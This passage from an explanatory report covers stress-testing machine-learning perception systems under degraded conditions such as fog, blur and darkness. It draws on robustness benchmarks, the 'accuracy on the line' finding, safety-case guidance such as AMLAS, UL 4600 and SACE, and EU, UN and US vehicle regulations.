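Most of the 133 alterations reduce accuracy only slightly. Depending on the model, between 5 and 13 of them reduce it by more than a tenth of its value on unaltered images, and a person looking at the pictures would have trouble guessing which ones. Strong darkening lowers accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild frosted-glass blur, which leaves the scene easy to recognise, lowers it by 8.1. The largest losses come from resampling (changing the number of pixels), elastic distortion and zoom blur. Turning the image upside down lowers accuracy more than 39 of the 42 other alterations do at full strength.

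Accuracy on clean images doesn't predict the worst case here either. Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B both score 88.4% on clean images, but in degraded conditions Qwen3-VL-4B loses up to 26.3 points and Molmo2-8B up to 33.9. With 869 questions, the sampling error on each model's worst accuracy is about three points in either direction, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also cites only a weak correlation between robustness and accuracy on another benchmark, MMRobust-Bench, which covers 14 corruptions on seven sets of questions.

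Saxena and colleagues also tested the same models on a harder set of questions, MMMU-Pro, on which they score between 31% and 42%. The worst losses there are much smaller, from 5.6 to 14.5 points. Qwen3-VL-4B does slightly better on average with damaged images than with clean ones. But its score falls by only 7.1 points when it gets no image at all, so it depends little on the images. A small drop in a stress test can mean that the model is robust or that the task requires little vision.

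### Retaken photographs

Software produced all the damage in ImageNet-C and VLM-RobustBench. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used images degraded by a real camera. Earlier researchers had rephotographed 1,000 ImageNet photographs from a screen in 54 conditions and from printed copies in 162. Wei and colleagues ran 44 classifiers on the originals, the retaken photographs and versions with artificial damage.

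Accuracy fell so far that the researchers sorted the conditions by how much of it remained. They call a condition mild if the classifiers average at least 40% correct, severe if they average between 20% and 40%, and extreme below that. The conditions were designed to be hard, so they give little indication of how often a camera in use would meet them.

Because every degraded image has a clean original, Wei and colleagues could track how a model's output changed on each image. This reveals two effects that a drop in accuracy doesn't show. First, new errors and corrections partly cancel out. If degradation makes a model wrong on 12 images in 100 that it got right on the clean versions, and right on 4 that it got wrong, accuracy falls by only 8 points. Second, a model can keep giving the right answer while its confidence falls below the threshold at which the system accepts an answer. Accuracy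 stays the same, but the system discards the answer, so a pedestrian detector would miss a person.

Wei and colleagues then asked whether tests that need fewer resources could predict which images would fail. They took images that a model gets right when clean, ranked them by risk, and measured what share of real failures fell in the riskiest 20%. Choosing images at random would find 20% of the failures.

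| How the images were ranked | Failures found, retaken from screen | Failures found, retaken from print |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |
| Model's response to artificial damage | 67% | 45% |

These figures are averages over the mild conditions. The clean image reveals a good deal about which images are fragile, and artificially damaging it reveals some more. A tester who checked only the riskiest fifth of images would still miss a third of the failures on screen and more than half of those on paper.

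### Driving in simulated weather

A driving model has to act on the images it receives, so Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two kinds of software. One of them, SegFormer, labels every pixel of an image with a class such as road, vehicle or building. They trained it on computer-generated streets in clear weather, then compared its performance on a different street rendered in six kinds of weather. The score is the overlap between the model's regions and the correct ones, averaged over classes, where 1 is perfect.

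| Weather | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Clear | 0.663 |
| Overcast | 0.669 |
| Morning | 0.667 |
| Sunset | 0.685 |
| Rain | 0.385 |
| Fog | 0.365 |

The second model, DAVE-2, turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. In a driving simulator, it completed 64% of the test roads in clear weather, 42% in rain, 35% in snow, 21% in moonlight and 14% in fog. These percentages fit a total of 14 roads, although the description of the experiment mentions 15, so DAVE-2 completed nine roads in clear weather and two in fog. A published figure of 5% for dark, overcast conditions is probably a misprint for 50%, because the same table lists only seven failures. DAVE-2 fails on about a third of the roads even in clear weather, which is far below the standard of a commercial system, so the size of its losses can't be applied to cars on sale.

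The same image filters affected the two models differently. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied the filters at five strengths to both, and tested DAVE-2 on an easier set of roads that it always completed without a filter. Random bright and dark pixels cut SegFormer's average overlap from 0.66 to 0.41 but hardly affected DAVE-2, which still completed 96% of the roads in one simulator and all of them in the other. With artificial snow, SegFormer's overlap fell only to 0.64, but DAVE-2 completed just 30% of the roads in the first simulator. It completed 96% in the second with the same filter. A developer therefore can't use the harm a stressor did to one model to estimate its effect on another, or even on the same design trained and driven in another setting.

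### When fog affects two sensors at once

Many vehicles combine a camera with lidar or radar, partly so that one sensor can detect what another misses. Fog weakens this protection because it affects both camera and lidar. In the earlier example of fog with an optical range of 100 metres, a camera receives 22% of the light from a pedestrian 50 metres away. A lidar pulse has to travel there and back, so if the fog dims its infrared light about as much as visible light, only 5% of the pulse gets through. A lidar can detect very weak echoes, so these percentages are not detection rates. Radar uses much longer waves, which pass through fog with little loss.

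Shared weather also makes nominal scores misleading for the combination. Suppose a camera and a lidar each perform like the detector in the earlier example, which missed 2.19% of people overall: 40% of the 0.5% who appeared in fog, and 2% of the rest. If an engineer assumes that the two fail independently and multiplies their overall rates, the result is that both miss the same person 0.048% of the time. The correct sum treats each kind of weather separately:

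0.995 × (2% × 2%) + 0.005 × (40% × 40%) ≈ 0.12%

That is 2.5 times the engineer's estimate. Fog accounts for only 9% of one sensor's misses but two thirds of the cases in which both sensors miss the person, because the second sensor removes most of the failures in clear weather. The calculation still assumes that the two sensors miss people independently in fog. If both tend to miss the most distant people, the true figure is higher.

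### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence against separate stress tests comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They tested more than 3,000 trained models, from simple statistical methods to modern neural networks, on both ordinary and shifted data. For many shifts, plotting one accuracy against the other put the points almost exactly on a line, so a model's accuracy on ordinary data closely predicted its accuracy on the shifted data.

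Miller and colleagues tested 790 models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and on the same photographs with artificial fog. When both accuracies are plotted on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%, a straight line accounts for 99.0% of the variation in foggy accuracy (R² = 0.990). The pattern also holds for some real changes, such as satellite images from later years, where R² is 0.984 for accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data changes both accuracies but keeps the model on the same line.

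If this were true for every stressor, a developer could pick the best model for fog without any foggy images, and any work that raised nominal accuracy would also raise accuracy in fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich had already noticed that networks with similar clean errors tend to have similar errors on damaged images, and Miller and colleagues cite other work that found linear trends in object detection and magnetic resonance imaging.

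They also offer a simple theory of why this happens. Picture the images of two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. A classifier separates them with a flat boundary. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by *α* and their width by *γ*, and also moves them in a random direction. For any boundary that a developer chose without knowing that direction, the two accuracies then satisfy

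Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (*α*/*γ*) × Φ⁻¹(nominal accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The random movement hardly matters, because in so many dimensions it almost never lines up with the boundary. Every classifier is scaled by the same factor, so they all keep their order.

### Why a ranking does not give the miss rate

The same formula shows what the line does not determine. For example, two classifiers might have nominal accuracies of 95% and 99% and operate in two fogs, one with a ratio *α*/*γ* of 0.7 and a thicker one with a ratio of 0.5.

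| Nominal accuracy | Accuracy in thinner fog | Accuracy in thicker fog |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| 99% | 94.8% | 87.8% |

The correlation is perfect in both fogs, and the second classifier is always the better one, which is all a developer comparing models needs to know. But a safety argument also depends on the error rate, which for this classifier rises from 1% to 5.2% in one fog and 12.2% in the other. Its nominal score can't be used to predict which increase will occur, so somebody has to test models in a given fog to learn the ratio. The line can then reduce the testing needed for later models, as long as they are trained on the same data and face the same fog at the same severity.

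A high R² also depends on how widely the models' accuracies vary. Miller and colleagues included methods as weak as nearest-neighbour matching, which labels an image based on the most similar training images. With such a wide range of accuracies, a line can fit well overall even if the best models scatter around it. Developers of safety systems mostly choose among good models with similar scores, like the six large ones in the DINOv3 comparison.

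Some methods try to estimate accuracy on new images without labels, for instance from the model's confidence, which would let a developer test a model on a recorded foggy drive without labelling it. *ALSA* (2025), which proposes such a method, reports that every earlier method it tested was off by more than 10% on at least one dataset, while the error of the new method always stayed below 10%. An error of several percentage points may be acceptable for comparing models, but it is too large to support a claim that a detector misses fewer than one person in a thousand. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when the test data include groups for which a misleading clue from training no longer works. For example, a pedestrian detector might learn to expect people on pavements, which wouldn't help it detect somebody walking on a motorway.

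### Where the correlation breaks down

Miller and colleagues looked for exceptions to their finding, and the clearest among artificial shifts is Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel at random and lowers the R² on CIFAR-10 to 0.44. Under their theory, this may be because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. Random noise lacks that pattern, so it changes the shape of the clouds as well as their width. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same pattern as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that Gaussian noise can appear in low light, which makes this exception relevant to cameras at night. The exception may be weaker for larger photographs, since Miller and colleagues saw a more regular trend on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10 for every corruption.

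Training on other data can also move models off the line. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, models pretrained on ImageNet follow a different trend (R² = 0.881) from models trained only on wildlife photographs (R² = 0.536). Large pretrained models are trained on very different data, which may be why their nominal scores predict their mCE so poorly.

The most serious exception is in medical imaging. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from breast cancer patients at several hospitals, and models must classify each small patch of tissue by whether it contains a tumour. Miller and colleagues trained a range of networks on images from some of the hospitals, then tested them on new images from the same hospitals and on images from a hospital not in the training data, which stains and scans its tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored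 anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one, where random guessing would score 50%.

The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so the random seed does not fully explain it. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread without eliminating it. Miller and colleagues suspect that similar images are part of the cause, because many patches come from the same slide or hospital. To test this, they filled a version of CIFAR-10 with altered copies of a few photographs. Repetition in the test images increased the spread much more than repetition in the training images. Some of the variation at the new hospital may therefore arise because its images contain few independent cases, as with successive video frames. To find out whether a model that is 95% accurate elsewhere will work on its own slides, a hospital would have to label a sample of them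 from many patients and count the errors.

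## Deciding whether a safety argument needs stress tests

A safety argument needs a stress test in fog if the system could be used in fog, a perception error could hurt someone before anything else catches it, and the ordinary test set has too few independent foggy examples to show how often the system errs. It also needs one if it relies on a safeguard that fog might weaken, such as a second sensor. By these criteria, a photo-tagging app needs no stress tests and a driverless taxi needs many. Most systems fall between the two, and the answer depends on who or what would notice an error and how soon.

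### Five questions to ask in order

A tester should go through the questions separately for each stressor, because a system can be safe in darkness and dangerous in glare.

1. Can a perception error lead to harm before anything else catches it? If not, skip to the last question.
2. Can the degraded condition occur in use, including by accident? If not, record what prevents it, check that the prevention works, and skip to the last question.
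3. Does the nominal test set hold enough independent examples of the condition? If so, score them separately from the rest. If not, run a stress test.
4. Does the safety case claim robustness, independent sensors or a working fallback? If so, test that protection under the same stressor.
5. Does a law, standard or contract demand the test? If so, run it whatever the other answers are.

Errors differ in how much harm they can do. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) note that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than reading it as 70. They also explain that later software can catch an error, using the example of a pedestrian detector that is right in about 80% of single frames, in a car that uses the majority result from several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would find a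 pedestrian 94% of the time. But if fog cut the detection rate to 40% per frame, the majority would find the pedestrian only 32% of the time, which is worse than using one frame. A tester should therefore count a safeguard only if it still works under the stressor being tested.

Accidents matter because sensor input often degrades for reasons other than weather. Koopman and Fratrik, in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, list mud, salt spray, smashed insects, scratches and an empty tank of sensor-cleaning fluid. They also warn against dismissing a condition as unlikely, since a large fleet will encounter unlikely conditions frequently. If each car met a flash flood once in ten years, a fleet the size of New York's 13,437 medallion taxis would meet more than three a day.

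The number of independent examples needed depends on the miss rate the developer wants to show. The 0.1% limit discussed earlier requires about 3,000 examples without a miss, while a 5% limit requires only about 60. If the test set already contains enough examples, the developer only needs to sort them.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The tester has to read the safety case to answer the question about robustness, sensors and fallbacks. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) explain each of its three parts with a question: "What does safe mean?" for the claim, "Why do we think it's safe?" for the argument, and "Where's the data?" for the evidence.

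A broad safety claim usually rests on narrower ones. In an example from Koopman (2021), the narrower claims are that a car detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around those it has detected, and stops if it can't manoeuvre. Each claim has its own evidence. The developer might have excellent test-track results for the last two, but those results only apply to pedestrians the car has detected. If detection fails in fog, the whole argument fails in fog.

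The usual definition of a safety case, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces to a British defence standard, covers only "a given application in a given environment". The developer has to show that the system is safe in that environment, so if a self-driving taxi's operating domain includes fog at night, its safety case needs evidence that it is safe in those conditions.

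### The claim that nominal accuracy cannot support

Suppose a safety case contains the claim that the detector misses no more than 2.5% of pedestrians in every condition of the operating domain. As evidence, the developer offers the nominal result from the earlier example, a miss rate of 2.19% with a confidence interval that ends at 2.5%. That result supports only the weaker claim that the detector misses no more than 2.5% of pedestrians on average, over images from the same source as the test set. The miss rate in a single condition can be much higher, as it was in fog, where the same detector missed 40% of people.

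An average does put some limit on each condition. Since the misses in one condition can't outnumber all the misses together,

miss rate in condition *c* ≤ overall miss rate ÷ share of people who appear in condition *c*

If the overall miss rate is 2.5% and half the people appear at night, the detector misses at most 5% of people at night. If a tenth of them appear in rain, the limit for rain is 25%. For fog, with 0.5% of the people, the same calculation gives 500%, so the detector could miss everyone in fog and still have an overall miss rate of 2.5%. The same is true of any condition that contains less than 2.5% of the people in the test set.

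Gauerhof (2024) observes in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* that the method with the best benchmark score may not be good enough, while one with a lower average may be safe if it meets the safety requirements. For example, a detector that misses 3% of people in every kind of weather scores worse on average than the one above, but it would meet a limit of 5% missed in each condition, and the one above wouldn't.

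The developer also has to word the claim so that somebody can check it. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues build a robustness requirement from a precisely defined change to the image, a range for that change, and a statement of which outputs must stay the same. A requirement for fog might read: "In fog with an optical range of 100 metres or more, the detector still reports every pedestrian within 40 metres that it reported in clear air."

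Hu and colleagues used their method to test YOLO v4, a widely used object detector, on a street photograph. Using a model of human vision, they found that a person would not notice added random noise up to a variance of 0.067. They required the detector to give the same output for any noise up to that level. At a variance of only 0.001, it labelled a sign as a traffic light and detected a car it had missed in the original. This one image is enough to show that the detector breaks the requirement. Tests of this kind can't prove that another detector meets it, however many images it passes.

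Setting the range by human ability works well for faint noise but less well for dense fog. A person can't see a pedestrian 100 metres away in fog with an optical range of 30 metres, so a requirement based on human vision would not cover that case. The safety case would need a claim about speed instead.

### What UL 4600 leaves to the developer

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety cases of products that operate without human supervision. The first edition, issued in April 2020, covered light road vehicles. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced an edition that added trucks. The standard does not set a passing score for a detector in fog.

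UL 4600 leaves the meaning of "safe" largely to the developer. As *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* explains, the standard counts a system as safe if the risk that remains after mitigation is acceptable as the safety case defines it. That risk is for the whole vehicle, and the standard highly recommends adding the individual risks together. The rarity of fog is not enough to justify skipping the fog test, because fog's contribution to the total is roughly the time the car spends in fog multiplied by the risk per hour in fog. The developer can get the time from weather records, but somebody has to measure how well the car perceives in fog to get the risk per hour.

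The standard's long lists of things to consider, which Fratrik and Nneji label "#DidYouThinkofThat?", prompt developers to ask such questions. Underwriters Laboratories includes physical damage to sensors in the standard's scope and describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. It expects design teams to extend the lists for their own operating domain.

Outsiders learn little from a statement that a vehicle conforms to ANSI/UL 4600. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, an independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, and the company need not make the case public. The assessor may be a company employee, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. A city or an insurer that wants to know about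 fog should ask for the safety case's claim about fog and the test result behind it.

### How AMLAS brings robustness into the argument

AMLAS, the guidance from Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York, covers only the learned component and goes into more detail. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each ends with a template for part of the safety argument.

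The guidance uses a pedestrian detector to show how a developer derives requirements from a hazard. At the level of the car, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. A neural network has no concept of a crossing, so the developer translates this into requirements the network can meet, such as drawing boxes no more than 10% larger than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian. The developer then separates performance requirements, such as finding a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93, from robustness requirements, such as performing as required across the defined range of lighting and finding a person in any pose.

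AMLAS makes both kinds compulsory, and it treats flooded roads and sensor failure as robustness issues. It also requires a check, on data withheld from the development team, that performance holds up in adverse conditions. A developer who follows AMLAS therefore can't base the safety case on a nominal score alone. The lighting requirement is still ambiguous, though, because an average of 0.93 over all lighting might seem to satisfy it. Writing "in each lighting condition" would remove the ambiguity.

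The evidence also has to mean something to a safety engineer. For dirt on a lens, the guidance suggests measuring how much blur the network tolerates and relating that to something physical.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and published the entire safety case. The system runs only in a simulator, in a deliberately minimal operating domain, but the case still needed 34 pieces of evidence. The case relies partly on a monitor that detects images unlike the training data. Such a monitor needs its own test (see the fourth question above), in which someone feeds it degraded images and counts how many it lets through.

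Borg and colleagues tested the braking as well as the detector because testing a model alone misses many safety violations. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that a strong benchmark result for one model doesn't establish that the whole system behaves correctly or fails safely when conditions shift. Borg and colleagues also found that simulated training data particularly limited the value of their negative examples, the images that should not trigger the brake. Simulator evidence is therefore weak on false alarms, which can cause crashes by making a car brake hard for no reason.

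### Five systems

The table applies the questions to five invented but typical systems.

| System | Harm before anything catches the error? | Can the input degrade in use? | Stress tests for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo-tagging app | No | Yes, constantly | No |
| Factory inspection camera | Possible, if it checks safety parts | Only if the lighting or camera fails | Not of the detector, if a working check stops the line |
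| Warehouse robot | Only for hazards its safety scanner can't sense | Yes | Yes, for those hazards |
| Driverless taxi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X-ray triage tool | Yes, through delay | Yes | Yes, unless every patient's wait is short |

People give the photo-tagging app blurred and badly lit pictures every day, and it surely gets many of them wrong. When it does, someone may be unable to find a holiday photo. A wrong tag can also offend, which is a good reason to compare error rates between groups of people, but no safety argument depends on how well the app handles blur. Its developers may still test for blur to improve the product. Whether a safety argument needs stress tests depends on how the model is used, so if a clinic used the same software to sort photographs of wounds, its staff would have to start again at the first question.

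The factory camera looks for cracks in brake discs inside a closed box with fixed lamps. Nobody checks the discs again, so a missed crack could kill someone. But fog, glare and darkness can't get into the box unless something breaks. Under AMLAS, a developer can assume good lighting as long as they record the assumption, monitor it in operation and have a way to reduce the risk if it fails. Here a light meter could stop the line whenever brightness leaves the range that the test images cover, and staff could run a disc with a known crack past the camera at the start of each shift to detect dust or a shifted lens. An engineer should then spend an afternoon dimming the lamps and smearing the lens to confirm that the line stops. With the meter and the cracked disc in place, this test replaces the study the factory would otherwise need of how the detector performs at every light level.

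The warehouse robot carries shelves among workers. It uses a camera to recognise people, and a separate laser scanner with no learned parts cuts the power if anything comes too close. AMLAS allows a developer to set less demanding requirements for a learned component where such redundancy exists. Whether the scanner is enough depends partly on stopping distance. A robot that travels at 2 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 3 metres to stop. If the scanner reliably covers more than that, the robot stops abruptly but injures no one when the camera misses a person. But a scanner at ankle height can't sense a worker leaning down from a ladder into the path of the load. Only the camera protects that worker, so it needs stress tests in the dim aisles and in the low sun that comes through the loading doors. If the warehouse is dusty, the scanner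 needs testing in dust as well.

For the driverless taxi, the answers to the first four questions all support stress testing. No driver can intervene if the taxi fails to detect a pedestrian, its operating domain includes rain and night, and ordinary test sets contain little of the worst weather. The safety case also includes the claim that the sensors back each other up, but fog weakens camera and lidar together. Koopman recommends tracking how often several sensors fail at the same time. Testing each sensor separately in fog can't measure this, so the developer has to test all the sensors together in the same fog.

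The X-ray tool is the hardest case because its errors can harm patients even though a radiologist eventually reads every scan. The tool moves suspicious scans to the top of the queue. Suppose the radiologist reads those within an hour and the rest within two days. If the tool misses a collapsed lung because the patient moved and blurred the image, the scan may wait two days, and the patient may not survive that long. Blurred and poorly exposed images often come from portable bedside machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to be moved, so the tool may do worst on the patients who most urgently need their scans read.

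Review by a radiologist is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Under AMLAS, developers should consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and document how far an independent clinician scrutinises the result. A radiologist may read a scan less carefully if the tool has ranked it as routine. To test this, a hospital could give radiologists the same degraded scans with and without the tool's ranking and compare what they miss. The hospital could also avoid most of the need for stress tests by having every scan read within an hour, but the tool would then have little purpose.

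### Excluding bad weather from the operating domain

A taxi company whose cars don't drive in fog has less reason to test them in fog. Koopman and Fratrik accept that vehicles with a limited operating domain can ignore many of the conditions on their lists. The company doesn't have to show that its cars can drive in fog all day at full speed.

But fog can form during a trip, or a car can drive into it. For this reason, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the top of a safety case into two claims. The system must be safe inside its operating domain, and it must remain sufficiently safe outside it. One example is a car that meets a flash flood it couldn't have anticipated. Another is a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature drops, rain turns to sleet and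 then snow, and the robot can't detect the point at which it should have stopped.

Leaving takes time as well. Suppose a taxi at 50 kilometres per hour enters a fog bank, takes 5 seconds to recognise it and another 25 to find a safe place to stop. If it slows down only at the end, it travels about 400 metres in fog, possibly past a school. Handing control to a person may take at least as long. SACE cites experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to regain stable steering, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels almost a kilometre.

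Two things therefore still need testing. The first is whether the car recognises the boundary. SACE asks for evidence about approaching, crossing and re-entering it, and about recognising it too early, too late or by mistake. A car may have to rely on an indirect sign of the boundary. In one of SACE's examples, a car cannot measure rainfall exactly, so it treats its wipers switching to rapid as its rain limit. This is acceptable because the wipers switch before the rain reaches the true limit. A developer who uses a similar sign for fog has to show that it appears before the detector starts to miss people. SACE adds that testing alone may not be enough for a complicated boundary, because tests only sample it.

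The other is how well the car perceives during the exit. Excluding fog makes this test smaller but still necessary, since the car has to cope for half a minute while slowing down. The company also has to say who enforces the exclusion. Koopman (2024) and *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) both raise this question about safety cases that assume a particular environment. Fewer cars will meet fog if a dispatcher grounds the fleet when it is forecast, but forecasts miss local fog. Excluding certain conditions doesn't help with mud on the lens, because the mud stays with the car wherever it drives.

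The objection holds for the factory camera, because a closed box physically keeps the condition out. A rule against driving in fog is much weaker protection, because it doesn't physically keep fog away from the car.

### Relying on real-world mileage

Another company might argue that artificial tests can't add anything because its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles in all weathers without a serious crash. Real driving does have advantages, since it tests the whole vehicle in real fog and in situations that no tester would have thought of. Koopman (2024) calls the attempt to argue safety by brute-force testing a pervasive narrative.

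The weakness is that few of the miles are driven in fog. If 0.5% of the 401 million crash-free miles in Koopman and Wagner's calculation were in fog, the fleet would have driven about 2 million foggy miles. By the rule of three, 2 million miles without a crash show only that the crash rate in fog is below about one per 670,000 miles. That limit is 200 times the average rate for New York's taxis, which the fleet has to match. Human drivers probably crash more often in fog too, so a fair comparison would be less extreme, but the mileage still can't rule out a car that is very dangerous in fog.

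To get 401 million foggy miles, the company would have to drive about 80 billion miles in total. New York's taxis together drove about 941 million miles a year, so a fleet of that size would need 85 years. Even this estimate assumes that the foggy miles are independent and that the company never retrains the detector.

Driving those miles also puts other people at risk. If the cars crashed in fog at 200 times the taxis' rate, the first 2 million foggy miles would on average include three deaths or serious injuries. Some of the victims would be pedestrians who never agreed to take part. Koopman (2024) lists constraints that a vehicle must meet even if it reduces harm overall, and one of them is how risk is distributed. A safety driver lowers the danger, but a clean record then partly reflects the driver's attention. Tests in a fog chamber or on a closed track can use a dummy in place of a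 pedestrian.

Mileage becomes much better evidence if the company counts the pedestrians its detector missed as well as the crashes. It could record visibility throughout each trip, have people label the foggy recordings, and count every miss, including pedestrians who were never in danger. Misses are far more common than crashes, so a few hundred separate encounters with people in fog could reveal a serious weakness. This would be a stress test on real fog, and the company could collect the recordings with a human at the wheel before any driverless car carried a passenger.

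## Where laws and standards require tests in degraded conditions

Few laws name a degraded condition, such as darkness, and set the result a system must achieve in it. Most rules for driverless vehicles require the system to be robust or its maker to present a safety case, and someone must later decide whether that requires a test in fog. In the European Union, an authority makes that decision when it approves the vehicle for sale. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, so the maker would probably decide.

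The most detailed of these rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two closely related texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. The table groups these three rules by how much they specify in advance, and adds a US standard on automatic braking and an article of the EU's AI Act.

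| Kind of requirement | Rule | What it requires in degraded conditions | Force and status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pass mark | US standard FMVSS 127 | Braking for a pedestrian dummy in darkness without touching it | Binding standard, issued in 2024 with a deadline of September 2029 |
| Fixed pass mark | EU 2022/1426, rule on cutting in | Avoiding road users who cut in, whatever the environmental conditions | Binding in the EU since September 2022 |
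| Robustness, no set test | EU 2022/1426, clause on perception | "Adequate robustness" to bad sensor data and adverse conditions | Binding in the EU since September 2022 |
| Robustness, no set test | EU AI Act, Article 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy and robustness | In force, but duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Safety case | GTR No. 26 | Stating the weather and lighting the system is meant for, and arguing that it is safe there | Adopted; binds makers only where a country writes it into its own law |
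| Safety case | UN Regulation No. 185 | The same approach | Adopted by the forum but not in force; countries can object until 30 January 2027 |

### A fixed pass mark

US vehicle standards tend to consist of tests with a stated result because federal law requires them to be specific and objective, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically. A tester drives the car towards a pedestrian dummy in daylight and again in the dark, with low beams and with high beams. Darkness means at most 0.2 lux, well below the 1 lux that BSI uses as its limit for night. To pass, the car must avoid touching the dummy.

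The standard excludes rain and fog from the test conditions. This makes results easier to repeat on another track or another day, but a car can meet the standard without being tested on whether it brakes for people in rain or fog.

The EU regulation has a fixed requirement that covers all weather. It concerns a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian who moves into the automated vehicle's path, and it depends on the time to collision, which is the distance between the two divided by the speed at which they approach each other. The automated vehicle must avoid a crash if the time to collision at the moment of cutting in is longer than

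*v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

Here *v* is the closing speed, *β* is the braking the regulation assumes (6 metres per second squared for most vehicles), *ρ* is the 0.1 seconds the system takes to start braking, and *τ* is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. A bus with standing passengers can't brake as hard without throwing them over, so the regulation assumes 2.4 metres per second squared when another vehicle cuts in. At the same closing speed, the limit rises to 3.63 seconds, or about 60 metres.

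The vehicle must meet these limits "independently of environmental conditions". In fog with an optical range of 50 metres, about 20% of the light from an object 27 metres away reaches a camera directly, but less than 3% from one 60 metres away. The clause is therefore much harder for a bus's perception system to meet than for a car's. It applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in, but the regulation's definitions don't cover "visible", so a manufacturer and an authority could disagree about whether the rule applied in thick fog.

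On snow, the clause can be impossible to meet. If a snowy road limits braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, a car with a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour needs about 3.6 seconds to avoid the crash, but the regulation allows only 1.64. Driving more slowly doesn't help, because the time allowed also shrinks and is always less than the car needs. The maker can exclude snow from the operating domain. It can also use different values from the regulation's, as long as it documents them, shows that the vehicle is still safe and supports them with data from vehicles in service.

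The regulation's clauses on turning across traffic apply to dry roads in good condition, while its requirements for pedestrians crossing the road, in town or in the country, don't specify weather or light. At speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, the vehicle must avoid hitting anyone in plain view who crosses at up to 5 kilometres per hour. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 kilometres per hour.

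However, a maker whose operating domain includes night can't limit the pedestrian rule to daylight. A separate clause extends the pass and fail criteria to every safety-relevant combination of conditions, such as brightness, in the approved operating range. The regulation refers makers to the scenarios of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, for ideas on how to test pedestrian crossings.

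### Robustness without a set test

The EU regulation's general clause on perception requires "adequate robustness" against malfunctioning sensor data and adverse environmental conditions. It does not specify a miss rate, visibility level or rain intensity.

The maker declares the system's limits, and the approval authority then chooses test combinations of speed, target, road curvature and other parameters. These combinations must sufficiently cover environmental influences, and the authority must test in different environmental conditions within the operating domain. For any untested condition in the domain, the maker must satisfy the authority that the vehicle is still under safe control.

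A maker might seek approval for a shuttle on a fixed route, with an operating domain that includes night and fog with an optical range of 100 metres or more. The authority can test the shuttle at night on a track, but it may not be able to wait for suitable fog, in which case the maker has to supply the evidence. A stress test in fog is the obvious choice, although the regulation doesn't explicitly require one. The regulation allows simulation for situations that are difficult to stage, but the maker has to show that the simulator's results match those of physical tests. Simulation also can't replace the minimum set of physical tests.

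That minimum set includes 14 situations with something in the lane, such as a stationary pedestrian, a pedestrian crossing at 5 kilometres per hour and a cyclist crossing at 15. None specifies the weather or the light. Another test checks for false alarms. The vehicle must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. A careful authority would repeat this test on a wet road at night, when a manhole lid reflects the headlights.

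The regulation is more specific about faults than about weather. The authority must check how the system reacts to a fault in any single unit by feeding in signals that imitate the failure, which would cover a camera that stops sending images. A dirty lens is different because the camera still sends plausible images. The maker must describe how it keeps the vehicle safe when dust, water, ice or bad weather affects performance. A description is weaker evidence than a test, so a maker that expects mud on its lenses should test the system with muddy lenses and count how often it misses something.

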